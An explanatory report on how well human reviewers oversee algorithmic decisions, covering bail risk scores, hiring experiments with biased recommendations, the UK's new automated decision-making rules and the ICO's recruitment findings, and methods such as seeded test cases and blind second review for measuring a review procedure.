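Albright also found that, within the same courtroom, judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. An organisation that looks for side effects therefore needs to compare override rates by group, both for each reviewer and across the organisation.

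Neither Kentucky study was randomised. Other things may have changed in the state after 2011, and researchers can adjust only for changes they know about. But both studies followed a whole state for years, which neither the Wisconsin nor the Utah analysis did.

### Do people and software do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments on many different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so it would typically have been better to leave the task entirely to the person or entirely to the software.

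That comparison is demanding because an organisation often does not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better. Picking the winner afterwards also tends to overstate its performance, since part of its lead may be luck. Article 22 may also rule out leaving the decision to the software. For a bank that has to involve an officer, the more practical finding is that the software usually helped people.

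The results also varied widely around the average. Combinations of a person and software did worse in tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image, than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They tended to beat both the person and the software where the person was better, and to do worse than the software alone where the software was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore advice.

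Dane County does not fit this pattern well. The judge seems to have been better than the score, at least at avoiding unnecessary bail, yet adding the score brought no measurable improvement. The trial may have been too small to detect one. The judge may also have already known most of what was in the score, since judges regularly see criminal records.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), found that the quality of overrides varies greatly from judge to judge. To account for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they compared strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases, since a lenient judge releases some of the people a strict one would detain. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An average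 for a whole court can therefore hide a few judges whose overrides are valuable among many whose overrides are not.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes from the research that people generally can't oversee algorithms as such policies expect, and argues that agencies should produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The two randomised trials partly support this. They show that a score can change a judge's decisions without clearly improving them, but also that the effect differs between courts, so agencies would need evidence about their own procedure.

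People may also do badly with AI in experiments because they have no chance to learn when it is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the experiments in the meta-analysis and finds that most did not tell participants after each case whether they had been right. Combinations of people and AI did relatively better in the experiments that gave this feedback.

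Like the bank, judges get feedback on only one kind of mistake, in their case wrongful releases. A judge who learns only from those will probably become stricter over time, with or without a risk score. A randomised trial can correct part of this imbalance by showing a court's judges whether a change in procedure has made unnecessary bail more or less common, though it can't show which defendants were affected.

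## Hiring: experiments with recruiters and an audit of employers in Britain

Employers use software to score CVs, written answers and recorded interviews, and many then have a recruiter choose from the results. They may hope the recruiter will notice if the software favours men or white applicants. In two large experiments, people who saw discriminatory recommendations mostly failed to correct them. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better, possibly because they also searched for candidates themselves. In Britain, the data protection regulator found that many employers thought a person was deciding when nobody was properly reviewing the applicants they rejected.

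### Fair and discriminatory advice for 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, built a fair and a discriminatory version of the same software and tested whether professionals would treat the two differently. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had more than 500 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained software to predict from these people's details who would do well. The discriminatory version, which they called "generic", used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

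In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals from the two countries played the employer or the lender. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, knowing that they could earn more if the chosen applicant did well. About a third saw only the six facts about each applicant. The others also saw the software's grades, one for each fact and one overall. The generic version could give a man two pluses for being male and a woman two minuses for being female. The researchers told participants how their version worked, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

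The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the generic version as often as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without software, participants somewhat favoured women and Germans. The generic version favoured men and Germans, and its advice turned participants' preference for women into a preference for men. The detailed results in a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), support a more cautious claim, that the generic version reduced the disadvantage for men overall and reversed it among male participants. In both publications, the generic version made Italians less likely to be chosen.

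The fair version removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. German participants still preferred German applicants, although the software ignored nationality. Before the task, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and most favoured their own nationality. The more strongly someone preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this link was about equally strong whether they used the fair version, the generic version or no software. The final choices therefore reflected both the software's bias and the participant's. A recruiter who prefers Germans is unlikely to correct software that is biased towards them, and may override neutral software. The researchers had also feared that accurate, neutral advice would help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but found no sign of this.

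Participants would have earned more by following the recommendations of either version. The loans that bankers made with the generic version's help returned 110 points on average, while the applicants it recommended would have returned 120. With the fair version, the figures were 107 and 115. The software's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers trained it on data from the same applicants and held none back for testing. The generic version did better than the fair one in both hiring and lending, so an employer that compared them only on performance would have picked the generic version, which was discriminatory.

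Asking recruiters how much they relied on software would have revealed little. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to follow its recommendations, and participants rated the generic version as no less fair than the fair one, despite the warning. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their job as representing their employer's view. They were reluctant to challenge company guidelines and wanted clearer instructions on when to override a recommendation.

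Participants were hiring a stranger to add up numbers, without an interview or a CV, which is very different from filling a real vacancy. They may have followed the advice so rarely because they had little reason to trust it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion more than automation bias, which fits the 55% figure. Discrimination can therefore persist despite human review, even when reviewers often disregard the advice.

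### Equally good CVs, biased recommendations

Participants in a 2025 University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, followed the software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited members of the public in the United States through an online platform and used data from 528 of them. Many had little or no experience of hiring.

Participants completed four rounds, each for a different vacancy. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people for interview. Two of the CVs belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, whose names and club memberships indicated their background. The researchers gave these four candidates work histories that other volunteers had rated as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In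 every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other rounds, the software recommended one candidate from each group, or favoured one group moderately or completely. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied preferences they had measured in three real language models. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant picked both white candidates and only one of the others, based on 1,526 completed rounds.

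| Software's recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

For high-paid jobs, completely biased recommendations moved people's choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. When the bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the software did, to within six points. Some of the effects of moderate bias could be due to chance, including the drop from 41% without recommendations to 23% for low-paid jobs.

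These participants were not necessarily careless. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so someone who couldn't decide between them lost nothing by taking the software's advice. A single round also gave them little reason to suspect bias, because unbiased software picking two of the four at random would pick both white candidates one time in six. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time would also find bias hard to detect, because it becomes visible only across many shortlists.

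The equal CVs may also explain why the software had so much more influence here than in the European experiment. Gaudeul's participants compared applicants who differed in education, income and age, and had opinions about all three, while Wilson's had to choose between equally strong applicants. Software may therefore influence reviewers most in close cases, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

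A low opinion of the software did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, the probability of favouring white candidates for high-paid jobs still fell by about 45 points when the software always recommended the other candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by 49 points on average when the bias ran against a common stereotype. They hardly changed them when it matched one, such as white candidates for high-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at resisting a bias they recognise. This part of their analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason to test reviewers with unfamiliar biases as well as obvious ones.

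The researchers also tried an implicit association test, which employers often use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, such as a racial group and high status. Taking the test before choosing candidates seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype. However, none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant, and people's scores did not predict their choices. This result is not enough to justify buying such training.

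### When recruiters also search for themselves

More encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, which they can look through or skip before searching the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They compared the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men in the database, using a ratio in which 1 means equal rates.

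| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if the portal had contacted its top choices | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

If recruiters contacted 100 of every 10,000 men, the software alone would have contacted 70 of every 10,000 women, and recruiters using its list contacted 85. Reviewing the list corrected part of the imbalance, and the candidates recruiters found themselves brought the rates for men and women closer together. A recruiter who can only accept or reject the people on a list cannot contact a woman the software left off it.

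The portal had also hidden names, photos, ages and gender from recruiters, whereas participants in both experiments could see the characteristic on which the software discriminated. Hiding such details makes it harder for reviewers to act on their own preferences, but it does not remove bias from the software, which may have learned that bias from older decisions made when recruiters could still see names and photos.

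The study was not randomised. Recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on how difficult the job looked, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The advantage of using the list is small. Kaya and Bogers give it as 0.063 in one place, but their averages of 0.854 and 0.813 differ by 0.041. Kaya works for the portal, which has an interest in a good result.

A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination by itself, since a month with many construction vacancies would lower it. But recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 74 of 87 job categories, so the mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation. The study does not show who got the jobs.

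Better software could even weaken the recruiters' contribution. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality software but did worse than inexperienced ones when the software was good. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If the Danish portal's list improved so much that recruiters stopped searching, the procedure might lose the step that helped women most.

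### Articles 22A to 22D

British employers now have more freedom to do without a recruiter's review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. An applicant rejected by software in January 2026 therefore has to rely on the old article.

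The original Article 22 required an employer to meet one of three exceptions before letting software alone make a significant decision. The new UK rules usually allow this if the employer provides safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The reform goes further than the EU's proposal, which would still require an exception.

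Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a token review does not change its status. In the EU, the test of meaningful involvement still comes mainly from guidelines.

The ICO's *Key findings* explain that, under Article 22B, the old restrictions now apply only to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. Employers could easily overlook this, because CVs often contain such data. Many of the CVs in the Washington experiment mentioned membership of a Black, Asian or Hispanic student association. An employer whose software scored that line might be unintentionally basing a decision partly on ethnic origin.

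Article 22C requires the employer to tell people about such decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to adjust the rules by regulation.

### What British employers believed about their own hiring

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO about the software they used in hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, describes these talks as voluntary and "not an audit or investigation". Employers with something to hide had little reason to take part, so practice at other employers may be worse. The ICO did not publish how many of the participating employers fell short.

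Most of the employers believed that their software only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

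In one of its case studies, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but mainly reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A green candidate therefore gets a human decision and a red candidate an automated one, even though they applied for the same job and the same manager clicked on both names.

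Reading only the applications marked green saves the manager a lot of time. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours, and reading only the tenth marked green would take 50. The company presumably bought the software to avoid reading every application.

A manager who reads only the green applications can remove someone the software rated too highly, but cannot reconsider someone it rated too low. If the software marks women down unfairly, they will be among the red candidates, whose applications nobody reads. The Danish recruiters improved the balance largely by looking beyond the candidates the software had ranked highest.

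Because these employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they did not provide the safeguards the law requires for such decisions, and their privacy notices did not fully inform candidates. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. Only a few regularly checked their hiring outcomes for bias. The ICO did not examine those outcomes itself, so its findings cannot show how many good applicants the employers lost or whether the software discriminated.

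Some employers openly automate rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey comes from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, so it is a weak basis for a national estimate, but it suggests that the practice is not rare.

### The regulator's test of human involvement

The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If the person applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate, the decision is solely automated. A person has to be involved in this way for every candidate at every stage. In the ICO's example of a good procedure, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

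Choosing in advance how the software should weigh qualities such as adaptability does not count as human involvement in a decision, because nobody has yet considered an actual applicant. If it did, employers could claim human involvement in every automated decision, since people set up every scoring system.

The test does not cover yes-or-no questions that filter out applicants automatically, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. The ICO reasons that the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone, so there is no "decision" in the legal sense. This reasoning works for a legal requirement, but less well for one the employer has chosen. If an employer automatically rejects anyone without five years of unbroken experience, it will exclude many parents who took a career break, and under the ICO's reasoning they could not use the new safeguards. They might still have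 a claim under discrimination law.

A procedure can also pass the ICO's test and still discriminate. The participants in the Washington experiment read whole CVs, were completely free to disagree with the software and made every choice themselves, yet they largely reproduced its bias. The ICO therefore also expects employers to check for bias directly. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* lists regular testing and monthly bias reviews among the regulator's expectations. Discrimination is hard to see in a single shortlist, so these checks probably matter more for fairness between groups than an extra minute spent on each application.

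The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, together with its recruitment findings, and consulted on it until 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will remain available until the new one is final. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a code of practice that the ICO has a legal duty to prepare. The wording may change, so employers should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

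### Honest automation or no review at all

Rejected applicants could also gain from the new law, which the government calls a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The old Article 22 encouraged token review, which gave applicants neither a real review nor the right to ask for one. Now an employer can tell applicants that software makes the decision and have someone properly review the cases of those who object.

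The opposite worry is that employers with careful reviewers no longer have to keep them. In the example of 10,000 applications, suppose the software rejects 9,000 people, 450 of them wrongly. Reading all 9,000 files for five minutes each takes 750 hours. If one in 20 rejected applicants asks for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the total is 150 hours. Reviewing only on request will attract employers that want to save money, and the law now generally allows it.

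Whether applicants gain or lose from the reform depends on how carefully the employer reviewed rejections before. If managers only glanced at them and reversed nine of the 450 wrongful rejections, a right of challenge helps more people once over 2% of those wrongly rejected use it successfully. If managers read every file and reversed 180, more than 40% would have to challenge successfully, which is unlikely when most applicants never learn why an employer turned them down. The ICO's findings suggest that glancing was common, at least for low-scoring candidates. This favours the reform, but the findings come from a small and unrepresentative sample of more than 30 British employers that volunteered.

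The reform also leaves employers some reason to falsely claim meaningful human involvement, since the claim lets them avoid informing applicants about automated decisions and reviewing their cases on request. They have less reason than before, because most decisions are no longer unlawful just for being automated. Much will depend on whether the ICO checks such claims against what managers do.

A right of challenge is also a poor remedy for discrimination. A woman marked down by biased software sees only her own rejection, and a reviewer who reopens her file may find a reasonable case for either result. Only the employer can compare how women and men fared across all 10,000 applications, and few of the employers that spoke to the ICO made this comparison regularly.

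## How to test a review procedure

An employer can discover a biased pattern by comparing outcomes for women and men, but the comparison won't show how many wrong rejections its recruiters corrected. To measure that, the employer needs cases with known right answers. The methods are much the same for recruiters, loan officers and case workers, so an invented benefits office can serve as the example for all three.

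Suppose software at the office assesses applications for rent support and recommends refusing 1,000 of them in a month. Of these applicants, 200 are entitled to the money and 800 are not. Case workers review every recommendation and can override any of them.

### Two teams with the same override rate

If the case workers confirmed everything, the office would make 200 errors. They remove an error when they override a wrong refusal and add one when they override a correct refusal. With a detection rate d and a false-override rate f, the number of errors left after review is

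200(1 − d) + 800f

Three teams could produce these results.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| False-override rate | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 | 280 |
| Wrongful refusals left | 100 | 180 | 40 |
| Wrongful payments added | 0 | 80 | 120 |
| Total errors | 100 | 260 | 160 |

Teams A and B both override 10% of the recommendations, so a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart. Yet Team A halves the errors, while Team B leaves 260, more than there would be without review. Team B overrides wrong and correct refusals at the same rate, as would be expected if it picked them at random. Because correct refusals outnumber wrong ones four to one here, review reduces errors only if the detection rate is more than four times the false-override rate.

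Counting errors gives wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equal weight, even though someone wrongly refused rent support may lose their home, while a wrongful payment costs the office money. If a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment, Team C does better than Team A, because it prevents 60 more wrongful refusals but leads to 120 more wrongful payments.

Team B is not the best choice under any weighting of the two errors. The office would do better to follow the software if a wrongful refusal is less than four times as bad as a wrongful payment, and to pay all 1,000 applicants if it is more than four times as bad. The office should choose the weighting before it sees any results, or managers may pick one that favours the existing procedure.

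### Walking through the procedure

The simplest test is to sit beside a case worker and follow a few applications from the recommendation to the decision letter. Draft guidance from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests doing this to see what reviewers see, and notes that it may require synthetic data. The tester also reads the instructions, training records and workload rules. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes points to look for, such as a maximum workload per shift, an override button that is easy to reach, and the authority to halt the whole system without reprisal.

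A walkthrough can reveal a limit on the detection rate before anyone measures it. If 40 of the 200 wrong refusals come from misread tenancy agreements that case workers cannot open, and nothing else in the file reveals the mistake, they can detect at most 160 of the 200, or 80%, however careful they are.

A case worker who is being observed will probably open every attachment, but may not do so unobserved on a busy Friday. Documents are even less reliable than observation, because they describe the procedure that managers intended. The ethical risks are small, though a demonstration should not use an applicant's medical or financial details when an invented file would do.

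### A trial on past cases

Next, the office can give case workers old files, with the names and final decisions removed, and ask them to review the software's recommendations. A panel of experienced colleagues first decides each case without seeing the recommendation, and their decisions serve as the answer key. This lets the office measure both rates before the procedure affects any applicant. The office can also compare two versions of the screen by assigning them to case workers at random.

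Green proposes testing designs first on members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then testing the most promising ones on the staff who will do the work. For the benefits office, tests on the public could show whether people understand a new screen, but not whether a trained case worker would notice an error in a tenancy agreement.

Mistakes in the answer key distort the result. Suppose Team A reviews the 1,000 files, and the panel misjudges 5% of both the wrong and the correct refusals. The panel then labels 230 refusals as wrong, including 40 that were correct. Team A overrides 95 of those 230, so its detection rate appears to be 41% when it is really 50%. Having two panels judge the files separately and discuss their disagreements would reduce these mistakes.

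A random sample of files is better than a set of refusals that applicants overturned on appeal, which are easy to collect but contain the kinds of error that applicants notice. Case workers in a trial know that nobody will lose a home because of their answer, and they can't phone the applicant, so they could perform better or worse than usual.

The office needs a legal basis for reusing the files. It should also keep a secure way to identify the applicants, because the panel may find that someone who was refused support was entitled to it. It would be wrong to use that person's case in the test and leave the refusal in place.

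### Planting errors among real work

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, which the office places in the ordinary queue. Case workers handle it under their usual time pressure, without knowing that it is a test. The Dutch draft calls this "mystery shopping" and suggests introducing misleading data or outputs at regular intervals to check whether reviewers detect them.

To estimate a detection rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the office needs about 384 seeded cases with wrong recommendations:

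1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

An office that handles 1,000 real cases a month and adds one deliberately wrong test case for every 20 real ones collects 50 test cases a month. At that rate, it needs nearly eight months to collect the roughly 385 required for a margin of error of five percentage points. A margin of ten points requires 96 test cases, which takes about two months.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar. If eight people review 48 seeded cases each, even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's results means the 384 cases give only as much information as about 115 independent ones. The margin of error grows from five percentage points to about nine. Spreading the cases over more reviewers reduces the margin more than giving the same eight people more cases.

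The office must also seed correct refusals to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. This false-override rate needs a more precise estimate than the detection rate, because each percentage-point increase in false overrides adds eight errors, while each point increase in detection removes only two. With 384 seeded correct refusals, a false-override rate near 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, or 24 errors in either direction.

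Gaube and colleagues observe that how well oversight works depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect. An office that plants only obvious errors, such as misplaced decimal points, will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes. The planted errors should resemble those found in the trial on past cases, in roughly the same proportions.

No real applicant should receive a letter or lose a payment because of a seeded case. The safest seeded case is a closed file with a new identity and one altered fact. Someone outside the team must stop the decision before it takes effect. The EDPS checklist recommends seeding cases only where this does not harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. Reviewing 768 seeded files for 15 minutes each would take 192 hours, so without extra staff, real applicants would wait longer.

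Staff should know in advance that test cases exist, but not which cases they are. A case worker who expects a reprimand for each missed error may start overriding anything that looks slightly odd, which would raise the false-override rate.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have much more experience with seeded cases. Their X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Security officers learn immediately whether they spotted it. At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

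Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers found 88% of the inserted threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

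An officer who recognises the flaw can score well without being good at finding weapons. Other tests give far worse results, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so the gap does not measure how much the inserted images inflate officers' scores, but it is a good reason not to rely on one kind of seeded case. At the benefits office, a planted file might stand out because it has round sums or no earlier correspondence. Testers could afterwards ask a few case workers to pick out the planted files. If they do much better than chance, the test needs more realistic files.

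#### When errors are rare

Real threats are very rare, and people tend to miss rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in airport checks and cancer screening well below 1%. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that rarity reduces false alarms as well as detections, because people require more evidence before they report a target (a change in response bias).

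A trial in which half the recommendations are wrong would therefore probably overstate the detection rate in an office whose software is wrong once in 100 cases. Reviewing very accurate software can also add more errors than it removes. If 10 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, a team that catches half of them removes five errors. If it also overrides 1% of the 990 correct refusals, it adds about ten.

Seeded cases can make reviewers more vigilant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T and gave feedback after each of them. False alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more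 common, not just from the feedback. The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled those in the extra images.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

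Looking for a letter is much simpler than judging entitlement to rent support, so the size of these effects may not transfer. But if seeding makes case workers more alert, the measured detection rate applies only while the seeding continues. If an office plants only income errors, its staff may become good at finding those without getting better at spotting a wrong household size.

### Deciding before seeing the score

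Seeded cases show how often reviewers are right, but not how the recommendation influenced them. To find out, the office can have case workers record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. The Dutch draft calls this cognitive forcing, and the EDPS suggests it for non-urgent tasks. The test works best on seeded or past cases, where the office knows the right answer.

Suppose case workers initially want to pay 120 of the 200 entitled applicants and 120 of the 800 who are not entitled. After seeing "refuse" in every case, they abandon 30 of their correct decisions to pay, but also 90 of their mistaken ones.

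| | Before the recommendation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 80 | 110 |
| Wrongful payments | 120 | 30 |
| Total errors | 200 | 140 |

The 30 abandoned correct decisions are evidence of automation bias, yet the recommendation reduced the total number of errors by 60. Whether it helped depends again on the weight given to each type of error. If a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the case workers did better without the recommendation.

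Asking case workers to record a decision before they see the recommendation changes the procedure, because they may read the file more carefully or become attached to their first answer. The results may not apply to an office that normally shows the recommendation straight away. Green cites evidence that the extra step can improve decisions, so the office might choose to keep it, although it takes time. The office should not use the first decisions to embarrass case workers who changed their minds.

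### Withholding the score at random

As in the Dane County trial, the office can calculate a recommendation for every application but show it to the reviewer in only a random half of cases. If the software would refuse 1,000 applicants, reviewers will see the recommendation for about 500 of them and decide the other 500 or so without it. If a panel later finds 50 errors in the first group and 75 in the second, showing the recommendation probably helped, because chance alone would not usually produce so large a difference.

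Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in court, because entitlement to rent support depends mostly on facts that a panel can check both when the office paid and when it refused. The panel must not know which group a file came from.

This trial shows whether the recommendation helps the case workers, but they may still do worse than the software alone. To check that, the office has to compare their final decisions with the software's recommendations.

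As in Dane County, staff may apply what they learn from the recommendations to files that don't include one, so the trial could understate the recommendation's influence. Assigning whole teams to one condition for several weeks would reduce this problem but require more cases.

Random assignment is fair only while the office has no good evidence that one procedure is better. The office should exclude urgent applications, such as those from people facing eviction, and set a rule in advance for stopping the trial if one group does much worse. It should also correct every error the panel finds, including those in files that nobody would otherwise have reopened.

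### A blind second review

A second case worker can decide a sample of files again without seeing the recommendation or the earlier decision. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" from a sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. Parallel review is better for testing because the second person cannot copy the recommendation or the first decision.

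Disagreements show the office which files to examine, and the overlap between the reviewers gives a rough estimate of the errors that both missed. Suppose each finds 90 wrong refusals and a panel confirms that all of them are wrong. If 65 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

90 × 90 ÷ 65 ≈ 125

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. It assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. That is rarely true, because some errors are easy for everyone to find. These figures would also be typical if there were 200 errors, with each reviewer finding 80% of 100 obvious errors and 10% of 100 hidden ones. The office would believe it had found 115 of 125 errors, but 85 people would still have a wrongful refusal.

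Two case workers can agree because they share the same mistake. If both learned the same wrong rule about household income, they will reach the same wrong decision independently. A blind review also exposes private files to another reader, so the office should sample no more files than it needs.

### Logs and appeals

Once the procedure is running, the office can continuously record how long reviews take and how often staff override the software. The Dutch draft rightly treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation. If the override rate falls from 10% to 4% in the week after a new screen appears, the office should find out why. However, Teams A and B could have identical review times and override rates.

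The EDPS checklist suggests reviewing a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. A random tenth of the 1,000 refusals would contain only about 20 wrong recommendations. If reviewers had corrected ten of them, the estimated detection rate would be 50%, give or take about 22 percentage points. Several months of samples would give a more precise estimate. As the EDPS points out, the decisions have already taken effect by the time the logs are reviewed, and errors affecting people outside the sample may go undetected.

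Detailed logs also allow managers to watch every click. A case worker who knows that spending 20 minutes on a file will lower their ranking is less likely to review it carefully. Team totals are usually enough to detect a problem, and the office can look at individual records when it has a specific reason.

On appeal, applicants can supply new facts that even a good panel may lack. The Dutch draft recommends tracking complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. A cluster of successful appeals about one rule strongly suggests that the rule or its review needs attention.

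The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of reviewers' performance. If Team A leaves 100 people with wrongful refusals and Team B leaves 180, and 10% of Team A's group and 5% of Team B's appeal successfully, the office sees ten successful appeals from Team A and nine from Team B. Team B would look slightly better, perhaps only because its letters were harder to understand. Judging reviewers by appeals also gives the office a reason to make appealing difficult, so it needs to check the cases of a random sample of people who did not appeal.

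### Measuring side effects

A team can reduce total errors and still harm some applicants or its own staff. The office can measure the main side effects during the same tests.

| Side effect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Group differences | Detection and false-override rates for each group, with otherwise identical seeded files under different names |
| Delay | The typical wait and the longest waits, with and without review |
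| New errors | Correct recommendations that reviewers changed, and facts they entered wrongly |
| Loss of skill | Accuracy on cases without a recommendation, repeated every few months |
| Blame | Penalties after a mistaken override compared with penalties after a missed error |

An overall detection rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose 150 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants wrote in the national language and 50 used a translated form. If reviewers correct 90 refusals in the first group and ten in the second, the overall detection rate is 50%, but it is 60% for the first group and 20% for the second. The smaller group needs extra seeded cases, because 50 cases leave a wide margin of error.

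To detect a loss of skill, the office needs a measurement from before it introduced the software. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing reviewers' decisions without automated support. If accuracy on comparable files drops from 85% to 75% over two years, staff may be forgetting how to decide unaided. New recruits could also explain the drop, so the office should track the same people over time as well as the whole team.

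Blame is harder to measure, but fear of it can discourage overrides, as it did in the Polish job centres. Pressure from above can also discourage them, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. The EDPS reports that staff could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

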